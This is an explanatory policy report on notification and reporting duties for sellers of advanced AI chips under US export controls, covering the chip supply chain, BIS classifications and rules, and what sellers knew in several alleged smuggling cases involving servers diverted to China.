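# Notification and reporting duties for sellers of advanced AI chips in export-control enforcement

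## What are these duties, and who handles a chip before it is used?

Notification and reporting duties are legal obligations on a firm to tell a government agency about goods it sells, ships or holds. For advanced AI chips, the main agency is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Advanced AI chips are the data-centre processors, and the servers containing them, that BIS controls under classifications 3A090 and 4A090 of its Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Sellers of these chips must already file some reports with BIS, and researchers and members of Congress want to require more.

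The question of reporting duties arose because US controls depend on where a chip ends up, which chipmakers often do not know. Grunewald and Fist (2025) argued that chip smuggling into China was probably happening on a large scale and that BIS, with six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, had little capacity to look for it. Their working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, proposed that BIS collect a notice of every export, reexport and change of ownership.

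### From the designer to the customer who rents

Take one server with eight AI chips in it. A designer such as Nvidia draws up the chip and pays a foundry, a contract factory such as Taiwan's TSMC, to make it. A packager then joins the processor to its stacks of high-speed memory and seals the result into a usable part. (Sometimes the foundry does this too.)

The foundry and the packager know their customer, the designer, and have no commercial need to know who will buy the chip. They are less sure whether the designer is what it appears to be and whether the chip is controlled. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addresses both firms. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the current scheme, in which foundries and packagers start by presuming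 that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre chips. If the designer lacks "approved" or "authorized" status, the two firms have to rebut that presumption. In November 2026, BIS reduced the ways to do so for designers that are located, or have parent companies, in certain places.

BIS lets a foundry estimate the number of transistors on a die by multiplying the density of its manufacturing process by the die's area. The foundry doesn't have to count the transistors on chiplets (smaller dies that share a package) that another foundry made, so the packager may be the first firm in the chain to see the whole device.

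The designer sells the finished chips to a server maker, such as Dell or Supermicro, which builds the server and gives it a serial number. How much companies earlier in the supply chain learn about the server's user depends on the next sale. If a large cloud company orders directly, the chain is short enough that the maker, and often the designer, can identify who will run the server.

Many servers take a longer route, through a distributor that buys them from the maker, usually under contract, and resells them. Because a distributor may hold stock, there may be no final buyer yet when the maker ships a server. In that case, the maker's records trace the server only as far as the distributor's warehouse. BIS regards the lack of a known final buyer as a warning sign in itself. For advanced computing items, where a seller would typically know the final owner, BIS expects the seller to establish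 who that owner is before going ahead.

The distributor sells to a reseller, which usually has no contract with the maker. The reseller knows its supplier and its customer, but if that customer is another reseller, it may never learn the end user's name. Two or three such sales are enough to cut the maker off from the end user, even if no one in the chain lies. Grunewald and Fist observe that US chip firms, despite their money and central place in the trade, often don't know where their chips end up.

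A freight forwarder arranges the server's transport between these firms. It knows the collection and delivery addresses and how the paperwork describes the contents. It usually has no reason to open the box, and it may know nothing about the buyer's business. The buyer's bank can see who paid. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* advises banks to watch for payers with no apparent connection to the end user on the shipping documents. A reseller cannot make that comparison if it never sees the shipping documents for the next leg.

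The server eventually reaches a data centre. The company that runs the building may own the server, or it may only supply space, power and cooling to a tenant who does. In both cases, its staff can check in person that the server is there, which companies earlier in the supply chain cannot easily do. But a company that only supplies the space may never have dealt with the server maker, and may have no reason to know whether the server arrived lawfully.

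The last party is the customer who rents computing time over the internet and never handles the server. The cloud operator knows the account holder and how much computing the account uses, but it may not know who owns the account holder or whether the account holder is renting the capacity to someone else. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and it repeated the advice in 2014. BIS narrowed that position only on 19 November 2026, when its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect.

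The information needed to catch a diversion (the movement of a controlled item to a prohibited place or user) exists, but it is split among different companies. Grunewald and Fist define the data that would lead directly to enforcement as the identities of the exporter and the people in the transaction, and the serial numbers of the devices. The server maker has the serial numbers and the last reseller has the buyer's name, but the two may never have heard of each other.

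### The legal terms

BIS regulates three kinds of movement. An export takes an item out of the United States, a reexport takes it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes who uses it, or for what, within the same foreign country. For example, a company in Malaysia makes an in-country transfer when it sells its servers to another company there.

The foreign direct product rule can bring a sale between two Malaysian companies under US law, even if the chip was made in Taiwan and the server never entered the United States. Under this rule, BIS treats certain foreign-made goods as subject to the EAR because US technology or software went into making them. Morrison Foerster notes that, for advanced computing items, the rule still applies to destinations worldwide.

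A licence is BIS's permission for one of these movements. Whether a seller needs one generally depends on the item's classification, destination country, end user and end use.

Classification comes first. 3A090 covers chips, and 4A090 covers computers and assemblies that contain them; some related products, marked with a ".z" in other classifications, fall under the same controls. In October 2023 BIS (2023) rewrote 3A090 around a single measure of computing power, total processing performance (TPP):

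TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these operations make up most of a neural network's computation. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of the resulting values.

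Nvidia's H200, for example, can perform about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 2 × 495 × 16, or 15,840. Its TPP is the same on 8-bit numbers, because it processes them twice as fast. This is far above 4,800, the TPP that is enough on its own to put a chip in 3A090.a, the stricter part of the classification. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls in 3A090.a if its area is small enough relative to its performance.

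BIS also uses TPP to distinguish among controlled chips. In January 2026, BIS (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to sell certain chips to China. The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and the applicant must meet further conditions. The H200 qualifies. TPP can also be added up across all the chips in a data centre. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies above an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000, which is about 760 H200s, or 95 servers with eight chips each.

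Next, the destination. Country Group D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under US arms embargo. It includes China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong; BIS names Macau separately. Licence requirements for advanced AI chips extend well beyond that group, to countries in two other groups, D:1 and D:4, many of them in the Middle East and Central Asia. In November 2026 BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that the risk of diversion there was higher than normal. (Readers who look up that rule will find "Super Intelligence" where they expect "artificial intelligence". An executive order changed the term.)

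An address is easy to change, so BIS also considers the buyer's headquarters and ownership. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a seller needs a licence for any destination outside the United States if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. A Beijing company's subsidiary in Tokyo therefore counts as a Chinese buyer. This requirement dates from November 2023, but until the guidance came out in May 2026, sellers had reason to be unsure whether it still applied. In January 2025 BIS had moved part of it into a much broader regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, and four months later it announced that it would not enforce that rule's new requirements.

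The ultimate-parent test is separate from what the trade calls the Affiliates Rule, which concerns companies owned by firms on BIS's lists of restricted parties. The Affiliates Rule is not in force, because BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends it until 10 January 2027.

The ultimate-parent test depends on who owns a company rather than where it is located, and a reseller two steps from the end user is badly placed to find out who the owner is. How much that matters legally depends on the meaning of "knowledge". Under the EAR, a person knows a fact if they are certain of it or aware of a high probability that it is true or will become true. BIS can infer that awareness when someone consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids them. What one employee knows may count as the firm's knowledge. In its "Know Your Customer" guidance,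 BIS warns firms not to "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to steer customers away from discussing end use.

Unless some other provision requires a check, however, a seller that has seen no red flag (a fact about an order or customer that suggests possible diversion) may take the customer's word and proceed. The firm must not block information that reaches it in the ordinary course of business, but it need not look for more. Grunewald and Fist think this gives companies a reason to do the minimum. An exporter faces criminal penalties only for wilful violations, and BIS, which can impose civil penalties without proof that the company knew, is reportedly reluctant to do so. If they are right, some of the ignorance along the chain exists because companies risk little by not checking.

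### Three duties to tell

Reporting duties would require a firm to pass on the information it has. The three kinds of duty differ in what triggers a report.

A **transaction notification** is a routine report of every covered sale or movement, suspicious or not. For example, a server maker shipping forty servers to a distributor in Malaysia would send BIS the buyer's name, the delivery address and the serial numbers.

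A seller files a **suspicious-order report** when an order or a customer looks wrong, whether or not the sale goes ahead. For example, a three-week-old trading company might ask a reseller for two hundred servers but be unable to name a data centre to put them in. The reseller would refuse the order and still report it.

A **diversion report** covers a delivered item that has gone missing, been moved, changed hands or been tampered with. For example, a server maker would file one with BIS if it received a repair request from Shenzhen for a machine it had sold to a company in Thailand.

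Because notifications require no judgement from the seller, they are hard to get wrong, but nearly all of them will describe honest sales. They suit a supply chain in which each firm knows only its neighbours. If every seller reports its own sale, an agency can in principle link the reports by serial number and trace the server at least as far as the first seller who does not file. A suspicious-order report depends on somebody noticing a problem and being willing to write it down, but it can arrive before any chip has moved, and it can name a buyer who never completes a purchase and so would never appear in a notification. By the time the agency receives a diversion report, the chip may be out of reach, but the agency can start from a particular machine and its last known owner.

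These duties differ from licensing. A seller that applies for a licence must wait for BIS's approval, which BIS can refuse, whereas a seller that files a notification can go ahead with the sale unless the rule sets a waiting period. A rule can also combine the two. Under the November 2026 rule, a seller can ship to the five newly added countries without the new licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the seller meets certain reporting requirements. In effect, BIS accepts reports instead of requiring a licence where it considers the buyer low-risk.

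Due diligence is easier to confuse with reporting, because both begin with a seller scrutinizing a customer. Due diligence is a duty to check, so a firm that sees a red flag must inquire and weigh what it learns. If its doubts remain, BIS says it should either refrain from the transaction or submit the relevant information to BIS, normally as a licence application, and wait. A reseller that turns away the three-week-old trading company and tells nobody has therefore followed the guidance, but BIS has not learned about the buyer, who is free to try another reseller.

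## What did sellers know in the known smuggling cases?

In one US prosecution, two companies balked at a buyer's order for AI servers, and within three months he returned to the same server maker with a different customer's name on the paperwork. Apart from a few guilty pleas, almost everything publicly known about this case and others like it comes from charges that no court has tested.

### An order that came back

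Tommy Shad English, who ran an IT distributor in Georgia, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023 on behalf of a company in Thailand. Six hundred of them contained a chip that needs a licence for export to China, and English signed a certificate that the servers were not going there. Prosecutors allege that he and two associates planned from the start to send them to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*).

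In January 2024 English asked the server maker to add his associates to an email thread about its compliance review. The server maker replied that one associate's company was in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was on the thread. In February the chip's designer tried but failed to verify the end user in Thailand. The server maker then put the order on hold and refunded the part-payment, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. In April English asked for another 500 servers for a second Thai company, with another signed certificate, and that deal also failed. CRN thinks the server maker was probably Super Micro and the chip designer was probably Nvidia. An Nvidia spokesperson told CRN that the complaint "shows that our due diligence process works well".

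It did work on these facts, since the buyers got no chips. But both suppliers knew of a man trying to buy $170 million of servers for a customer nobody could find, and the law did not require them to do anything more. BIS learned of the order in early 2024 from an anonymous email with screenshots of the correspondence. Neither CRN nor the Justice Department mentions a report from either supplier.

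A duty to file a suspicious-order report would have brought BIS the same names at about the same time as the tip, so at first it would only have made BIS less dependent on chance tips. It would have mattered more in April, when BIS would have learned from a report on the second Thai company, a new name, that English was still trying. BIS could then have warned other server makers. Prosecutors did not charge the three men until March 2026.

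### A sale that never crossed a border

The case with the strongest proof is in Houston. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The Wire China reports that two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, have pleaded not guilty. The warehouse account below comes from a BIS agent's sworn statement against Yuan, which no jury has heard yet.

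Fox's statement in *Criminal Complaint* (2025) describes a Houston company, evidently Hsu's, that bought at least $60 million of chips from a large US technology company. For the seller this was a domestic sale, and the chips were collected from its own distribution centre. Somebody else arranged the export later, so a duty to report only exports would have missed the sale. That is a good argument for also covering changes of ownership, as Grunewald and Fist propose. The Houston company's bank was better placed than the seller to notice a problem, because it could see money arriving from China.

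The logistics company that stored the goods could see even more. The orders it received listed the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets, but not a description of the contents, which normal paperwork would include. A Chinese logistics firm sent "engineers" to open and test each shipment. The storage company's representative attended at least once, saw that the products were marked "Nvidia" and took photographs. The representative told federal agents all this in an interview on 10 May 2025, about eight weeks after one of the Houston company's consignments arrived. Two days later, an undercover agent watched two of the engineers cover Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", a brand that agents believe does not exist. BIS detained more than $30 million of equipment.

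So a diversion report from the storage company could have started the operation weeks earlier. But proposals that cover only sellers would not require storage companies to report.

The government already had reports of a kind, because US law requires an electronic declaration for most exports. A New York shipping company had been filing these declarations since March 2025. It described the goods as "adapter" products, claimed that they needed no licence, left the classification field blank and gave a destination near Toronto airport. It named the exporter as a Colorado company, but the address was a shared office where nobody had heard of that company. Agents queried these filings in May, when they were already investigating.

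More declarations from the same shipper would have been just as false. A notice from the original seller would have been independent of the smugglers, and BIS could have used it to ask the Houston company where its H200s were. Matching the notice to the export filings would have been harder, because the relabelled boxes carried new serial numbers.

### Promises to Dell and Super Micro

The sellers in the Singapore case had asked where their servers were going and were given an answer. In February 2025, Singapore's authorities charged three men with defrauding Dell and Super Micro about the destination. The transactions came to $390 million, according to Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025). The charge sheets, quoted in Reuters' *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*, allege that the men falsely promised the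 servers would go only to the authorised end users. Singapore Law Watch reports that the investigation began with an anonymous tip about servers going to Malaysia and possibly on to an unknown final destination.

Police later charged a fourth person in the case, the chief financial officer of Aperia International, in April 2026 (The Online Citizen, *Fourth individual charged in Singapore over fraud conspiracy linked to Nvidia chips*, 2026). In July, Aperia's former chief executive, one of the three people first charged, received nine more charges, three of them for money laundering (Alkhatib, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026).

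Prosecutors treat Dell and Super Micro as victims, and no public evidence suggests that either saw a red flag. There is therefore little reason to think that a duty to report suspicious orders would have produced a report. BIS would at least have learned from a routine transaction notification that a group of Singapore companies had taken delivery of $390 million of servers, and an officer could have gone to look for the servers. But BIS would not have learned of the onward sale to Malaysia unless the accused had reported it.

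The signed promises did not stop the servers from moving, but they were still of some use, because Singapore charged the lie to the suppliers as fraud.

### Doubts inside Super Micro

In the largest US case, prosecutors allege that insiders at the seller, Super Micro, took part in the smuggling. In March 2026 they charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice-president of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and posed as their end user. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

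Liaw pleaded not guilty (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). Sun also pleaded not guilty but signed a plea agreement in September, according to Farrell's *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (2026). Chang is at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says the alleged conduct broke its policies.

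Super Micro's compliance staff noticed that something was wrong, though they may have missed the scheme as a whole, and Fortune (2026) quotes the comment that the compliance function apparently did not detect it. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) reports from the indictment that the buyer was Super Micro's eleventh-largest customer in fiscal year 2024, with $99.7 million of purchases. As the buyer's orders grew, compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and that Chang helped to produce false leases showing that the customer had enough data-centre space for its servers. Forging those leases makes sense only if somebody had asked, or was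 about to ask, where the servers were.

Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor to carry out the late 2024 audit. For a stricter audit in August 2025, he and Sun allegedly filled the customer's warehouses with non-working replicas, and Sun reported to Liaw that the audit had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses and had gone smoothly. Gerut adds that Super Micro's compliance employee was off site at the time, being entertained at the customer's expense. Before a BIS inspection in December 2025, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas, and surveillance cameras recorded them.

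Two things about the August audit should have worried an honest auditor, even if every replica had been perfect. First, the servers were in warehouses. A company that buys scarce and expensive machines for its own use normally plugs them in, and a running server is much harder to fake than a boxed one. Second, the trick was public knowledge. The Information reported in December 2024 that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines, and Allen cited that report in written testimony to a House committee in 2025.

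If Super Micro's compliance staff had been required to report holds on shipments, BIS might have heard about the customer in 2024, before the busiest stretch of the alleged scheme, when at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. But the staff would have had to send the report without the consent of Liaw, a co-founder who sat on the company's board. His alleged knowledge might count legally as Super Micro's, but it would not have helped the staff file a report. A reporting duty would have achieved very little here if a sales executive could withdraw a report as easily as he could lift a hold.

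Sellers would have filed transaction notifications whether or not they suspected anything. The notifications would have repeated the false claim about the end user, but they would also have shown BIS how much that end user was buying. One purchase order in the Georgia case, which CRN obtained, priced 232 servers at about $61.8 million, or $266,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion buys more than 9,000 servers. The true number is probably lower, since some of the machines held newer, more expensive chips. Still, 9,000 such servers would draw roughly 90 megawatts, and BIS could have asked which building was supplying that power.

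The facts of an earlier Super Micro case are not in dispute. In 2006 the company pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran. The equipment had travelled through a distributor in Dubai. Gerut reports that Super Micro paid about $455,000 in fines and settlements to three US agencies, one of which noted that the company had not disclosed the violation voluntarily.

### Megaspeed

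On 8 December 2026 prosecutors widened the Super Micro case to include Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. The new defendant, Shuwei Shao, is a Chinese electronics executive and a fugitive. He allegedly used his companies as a front to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and customers in China, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Farrell also reports an allegation that Liaw told a broker to buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company and ship them to Megaspeed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announces charges against three men but not against Megaspeed.

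The Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed in 2024 because of its own monitoring, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales*. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after that, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*.

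Nvidia and the prosecutors also seem to disagree about who ran Megaspeed. Stanciuc reports that Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official that one Megaspeed executive was "not as important" there as she made out. Prosecutors allege that an executive whose career matches hers stepped down as managing director in November 2023 but kept a leadership role. They have not charged her. A seller that relied on the company's formal list of officers would have missed the alleged role.

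Another report naming Megaspeed as suspicious would have added little, because BIS already had the name. But BIS may not have known which firms kept supplying Megaspeed after Nvidia stopped. Notices from server makers and distributors, with delivery addresses, could have identified those firms, at least when the sellers knew where their servers were going. The suppliers may not have known that Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off, and a duty to report to BIS would not inform them unless BIS can pass a warning back.

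### A foundry that did report

TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, alerted the US Commerce Department itself after learning that a die it had made was in a Huawei AI processor. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to see what is inside, found the die in October 2024 and told TSMC. US rules had barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei since 2020. TSMC also stopped shipping to one of its customers, which news reports identified as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

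Government action followed TSMC's report quickly compared with the other cases. In January 2025, BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List, its main list of restricted companies, and issued its due-diligence rule for foundries and packagers. The press was already covering the affair by then, so these actions cannot be attributed solely to TSMC's report.

TSMC also had much of the relevant information from the beginning. A foundry works from its customer's design and order, so it knows how big the die is and how many the customer wants. TSMC could have asked why a little-known designer needed a large data-centre chip. It reported only after an outsider found the die in a finished product, long after the chips had left the factory. A duty to report implausible orders might have led TSMC to report earlier, if its staff had recognised the order as implausible.

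### How many chips get through?

Grunewald and Fist used a probabilistic model to estimate how many chips were smuggled in 2024. They simulated two smuggling routes many times, giving each uncertain quantity a range of possible values. Their estimate ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000.

In a partial search of three Chinese online marketplaces, Grunewald and Fist also found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers who gave a figure claimed an average stock of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implies around 100,000 H100s in all. Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers may exaggerate, and several may be advertising the same servers.

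*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, covers a longer period, through the end of 2025, and counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. Epoch AI first added up the diverted or missing chips in indictments and investigative reporting, which came to nearly 300,000. It then allowed for undetected smuggling and reached a median estimate of 660,000, about a third of China's total AI computing power, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

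The bottom of that range is close to Epoch AI's count from documented cases, so the rest depends largely on what share of smuggling investigators catch, which they can't observe directly. The total is about 600,000 if they catch half and 1.5 million if they catch a fifth.

The documented cases are also an unreliable basis for counting smuggled chips. Some involve chips that were never shipped, such as those in the 750 servers in the Georgia case, which should be left out of any count. The $160 million in Hsu's case includes both completed and attempted exports. Prosecutors usually give values in dollars, so researchers have to guess the price to estimate the number of chips. At the Georgia price and eight chips per server, the Super Micro allegations alone would come to about 75,000 chips. One case of that size can change a national estimate, and this one became public nine months after Grunewald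 and Fist published theirs.

Trade statistics can point to smuggling even when no one has been caught. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap of about $3 billion is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it, since the two countries may classify or value the same shipment differently. The figures also cover only one route.

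### What an honest employee could see

The warning signs in these cases were mostly ordinary commercial facts. Staff could see that the supposed buyer was missing from correspondence about its own purchase, that a customer had bought more servers than it seemed able to house, or that a shipping order did not list the contents of the boxes. Each of these has innocent explanations. In January 2025, Liaw allegedly urged his customer to speed up its orders because new US restrictions were due to start on 13 May. Even that hurry would have looked normal for a lawful buyer who knew about the restrictions.

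Only the participants knew that the servers were going to China, that the machines in the warehouse were replicas, or who a front company was buying for. A law requiring sellers to report diversion they knew about would therefore have produced almost no reports from honest sellers. The duty would have had to cover suspected diversion to produce a report from Super Micro's compliance staff or the suppliers in the Georgia case. In the Houston and Singapore cases, there is no sign that the original sellers suspected anything, so they would have told BIS about the sales only if routine notice had been required.

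These are also only the cases that were discovered, so they probably make smugglers look clumsier than they are. Several were discovered by chance. The Georgia and Singapore investigations each began with an anonymous tip rather than a supplier's report.

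## What must sellers already tell the US government?

No general rule in the EAR requires a seller to report an order it has turned down, even if it did so after seeing a red flag.

Sellers must tell the government some things, mostly about sales that went ahead. For advanced AI chips, these duties are spread across export declarations, a few special reports and one new condition that BIS imposed in November 2026.

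### Red flags

BIS's list of red flags had grown to 29 by 2026. The first twelve apply to almost any trade. For example, a buyer might offer cash for something very expensive, decline routine installation, give a freight forwarder as the final destination, or order a product that does not fit its business, such as BIS's example of a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. Many of the later flags concern chips and chipmaking. They include a new customer whose senior managers also work for a company on the Entity List, and a new customer that wants a product the supplier designed for such a company.

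On 13 May 2025 BIS published further red flags specifically for advanced AI chips. One is a customer that bought no such chips before October 2022, when the controls began. Another is a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers. A seller can estimate how much power an order needs. At roughly 10 kilowatts each, the 750 servers in the Georgia order would have needed about 7.5 megawatts, excluding cooling, and a real data centre should be able to document a supply of that size.

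The new red flags gave sellers more to check, but BIS did not add a duty to report the customers who fail.

BIS's advice to sellers whose doubts remain has varied. In the preamble to its January 2025 foundry rule, BIS wrote that a firm with an unresolved red flag should request an advisory opinion or apply for a licence, and did not mention dropping the deal. This probably does not send every unresolved case to BIS, as a literal reading would suggest, because a preamble explains a rule and is not part of it, and the guidance printed in the EAR still lets the seller drop the deal. BIS says that even this guidance does not change or interpret the EAR. A firm that is unsure whether it has encountered a red flag "may" telephone BIS's enforcement office.

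### General Prohibition 10

The tenth of the EAR's ten general prohibitions reaches furthest along the supply chain. Among other activities, it bars anyone from selling, transferring, financing, storing, transporting, forwarding or servicing an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred, is about to occur or is intended in connection with the item. No licence exception overrides this prohibition. It applies to banks, warehouses and repair shops as well as sellers, and "knowledge" has its usual broad meaning.

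Suppose a server maker receives a repair request from Shenzhen for a machine it sold in Thailand. BIS treats uncertainty about an item's licence history as a red flag, including in requests to service, install or upgrade the item. Unless the maker can satisfy itself that somebody had a licence to send the server to China, repairing it would risk a violation, so the maker refuses. General Prohibition 10 does not require it to tell BIS where the server is, even though that information may be the best lead anyone will get.

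If a warehouse learns that goods it already holds are on their way to China without a licence, it may not lawfully keep storing them or send them on. Its safest option is to notify BIS's enforcement office and ask for permission to deal with the goods, which the EAR allows. General Prohibition 10 can therefore produce a report indirectly, but only from a firm that has the goods and recognises the violation. A seller that refuses an order has no such goods to deal with, so it has no reason to contact BIS.

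### Export declarations, records and corrections

The most common filing is the export declaration, which the government calls electronic export information. An exporter or its agent generally has to file one in the Automated Export System for goods worth more than $2,500, and for goods of any value that need a licence. The declaration lists the parties, destination, value, quantity, item classification, and the licence or exception that covers the item. It is due 24 hours before loading for goods sent by ship and two hours before departure for goods sent by air.

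BIS compiles its reports on certain conventional arms from these declarations, so exporters file no separate report for them under Part 743 of the EAR, *Special Reporting and Notification*. BIS could in principle identify every declared export of AI servers in the same way.

US export declarations leave several gaps. They have no field for a server's serial number. The filer can label the consignee a "reseller", in which case BIS knows that the company is not the final recipient, but not who is. The filing duty also applies only to goods leaving the United States. If a manufacturer builds a server in Taiwan and ships it directly to Malaysia, nobody files a US declaration, even if the foreign direct product rule puts the sale under US law. The same is true if the server then moves from Malaysia to China.

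Part 762 of the EAR also requires sellers to keep transaction records for five years and produce them when BIS asks. These records include correspondence, notes and contracts, so BIS could have demanded the server maker's emails in the Georgia case once it knew to ask for them.

Under Part 762, a seller does not normally have to keep records of a preliminary inquiry that it turned down. It must keep them, however, if the inquiry proposed a transaction that a reasonably prudent exporter would think likely to lead to a violation. Sellers therefore already have to distinguish suspicious refused orders from ordinary ones, though Part 762 does not make them send the records to the government. A suspicious-order report could use the same test, and a firm that called the test unworkable would have to explain how it already applies it to comply with Part 762.

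One more provision comes close to a duty to report diversion. Under section 764.2(g) of the EAR, anyone who has made a statement to BIS in a licence application, an export declaration or a required report must notify BIS in writing of any change in a material fact. They must do so as soon as they have information that would lead a reasonably prudent person to recognise the change. For example, a seller that names a Thai end user in a licence application and then learns that the servers are going to Shenzhen must tell BIS.

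How long that duty lasts is debatable. A seller could argue that its statement described what the customer intended at the time, so a resale two years later does not make it untrue. But the provision does give routine reports value beyond the information they contain. Once a seller has reported a customer's name and address, it may have to tell BIS if they turn out to be wrong, a duty it would not have if it had reported nothing about the customer.

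### Voluntary self-disclosure

A firm that thinks it has broken the rules can report itself. It sends BIS's enforcement office a first notice and then has 180 days to submit a full account with documents. BIS accepts a much shorter account for minor or technical violations.

The reward is a lower starting point for the penalty. Under guidelines that BIS revised in September 2024, the starting point depends on whether the firm disclosed the violation and whether BIS considers it egregious:

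| | Firm disclosed it | BIS found out another way |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Up to half the value of the transaction | Up to the full value |
| Egregious | Up to half the legal maximum | Up to the legal maximum |

The legal maximum penalty for one violation is about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For an unlicensed sale of $10 million of servers, the starting point for the penalty in an egregious case is at most $10 million if the seller disclosed the violation voluntarily and $20 million if it did not. BIS then adjusts the figure for other factors, and it counts a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant apparent violation against the firm. BIS announced that policy in 2023 because firms had been acting as if staying silent carried no risk.

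A firm that discloses its own violation gets a reduced penalty but gives up the chance that BIS will never notice, so a firm that thinks BIS rarely looks will be slow to disclose. Self-disclosure also doesn't cover refused orders, because a seller that turned the buyer away has committed no violation and has nothing to disclose.

BIS has tried to encourage tips about other companies. Under the 2023 policy, it can credit a firm for a tip that leads to an enforcement action if the firm itself later faces a penalty. This may appeal to a company that expects to be penalised, but it is worth very little to a server maker that considers itself compliant.

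### The special reports in Part 743

Under Part 743, BIS collects routine reports on particular goods. Most of these reports don't concern AI chips, but they show what BIS has been willing to require from exporters, and in how much detail.

The oldest report supports the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 governments that coordinate export controls. Twice a year, exporters list certain sensitive items that they sent outside the group without an individual licence. They give only the classification, the number of units and the country, so governments can compare totals but can't use the reports to find a particular machine.

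BIS demands much more about high-performance computers. An exporter that sends a sufficiently powerful one to a destination in "Computer Tier 3", a separate country list that includes China, must report by the end of the following month. The report names the end user and a contact there, the carrier and the air waybill or bill of lading, and lists the machines by model and serial number. The exporter signs a certificate that it is accurate to the best of their knowledge. It goes to BIS's Office of Enforcement Analysis, by courier. (BIS warns that it will not accept reports sent cash on delivery.)

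This requirement has existed for decades and is close to the transaction notification that Grunewald and Fist want, but it fits the present problem badly for two reasons. BIS sets the performance threshold in adjusted peak performance, which counts 64-bit arithmetic, while AI chips get most of their speed from arithmetic on much shorter numbers. And Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where most of the alleged buyers in the known smuggling cases were based, are not in Tier 3.

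The report that drafters of later AI-chip proposals took as their model concerns thermal-imaging cameras. Since May 2009, exporters have had to report shipments of more than 100 cameras of certain types to Country Group A:1, which consists largely of US allies, unless they held an individual licence for the shipment. Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom are exempt. For each export, BIS requires:

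- who exported the cameras, and when;
- who received them (either the consignee or the end user), with contact details;
- the model numbers, the quantity of each model, and the serial number of every camera that has one.

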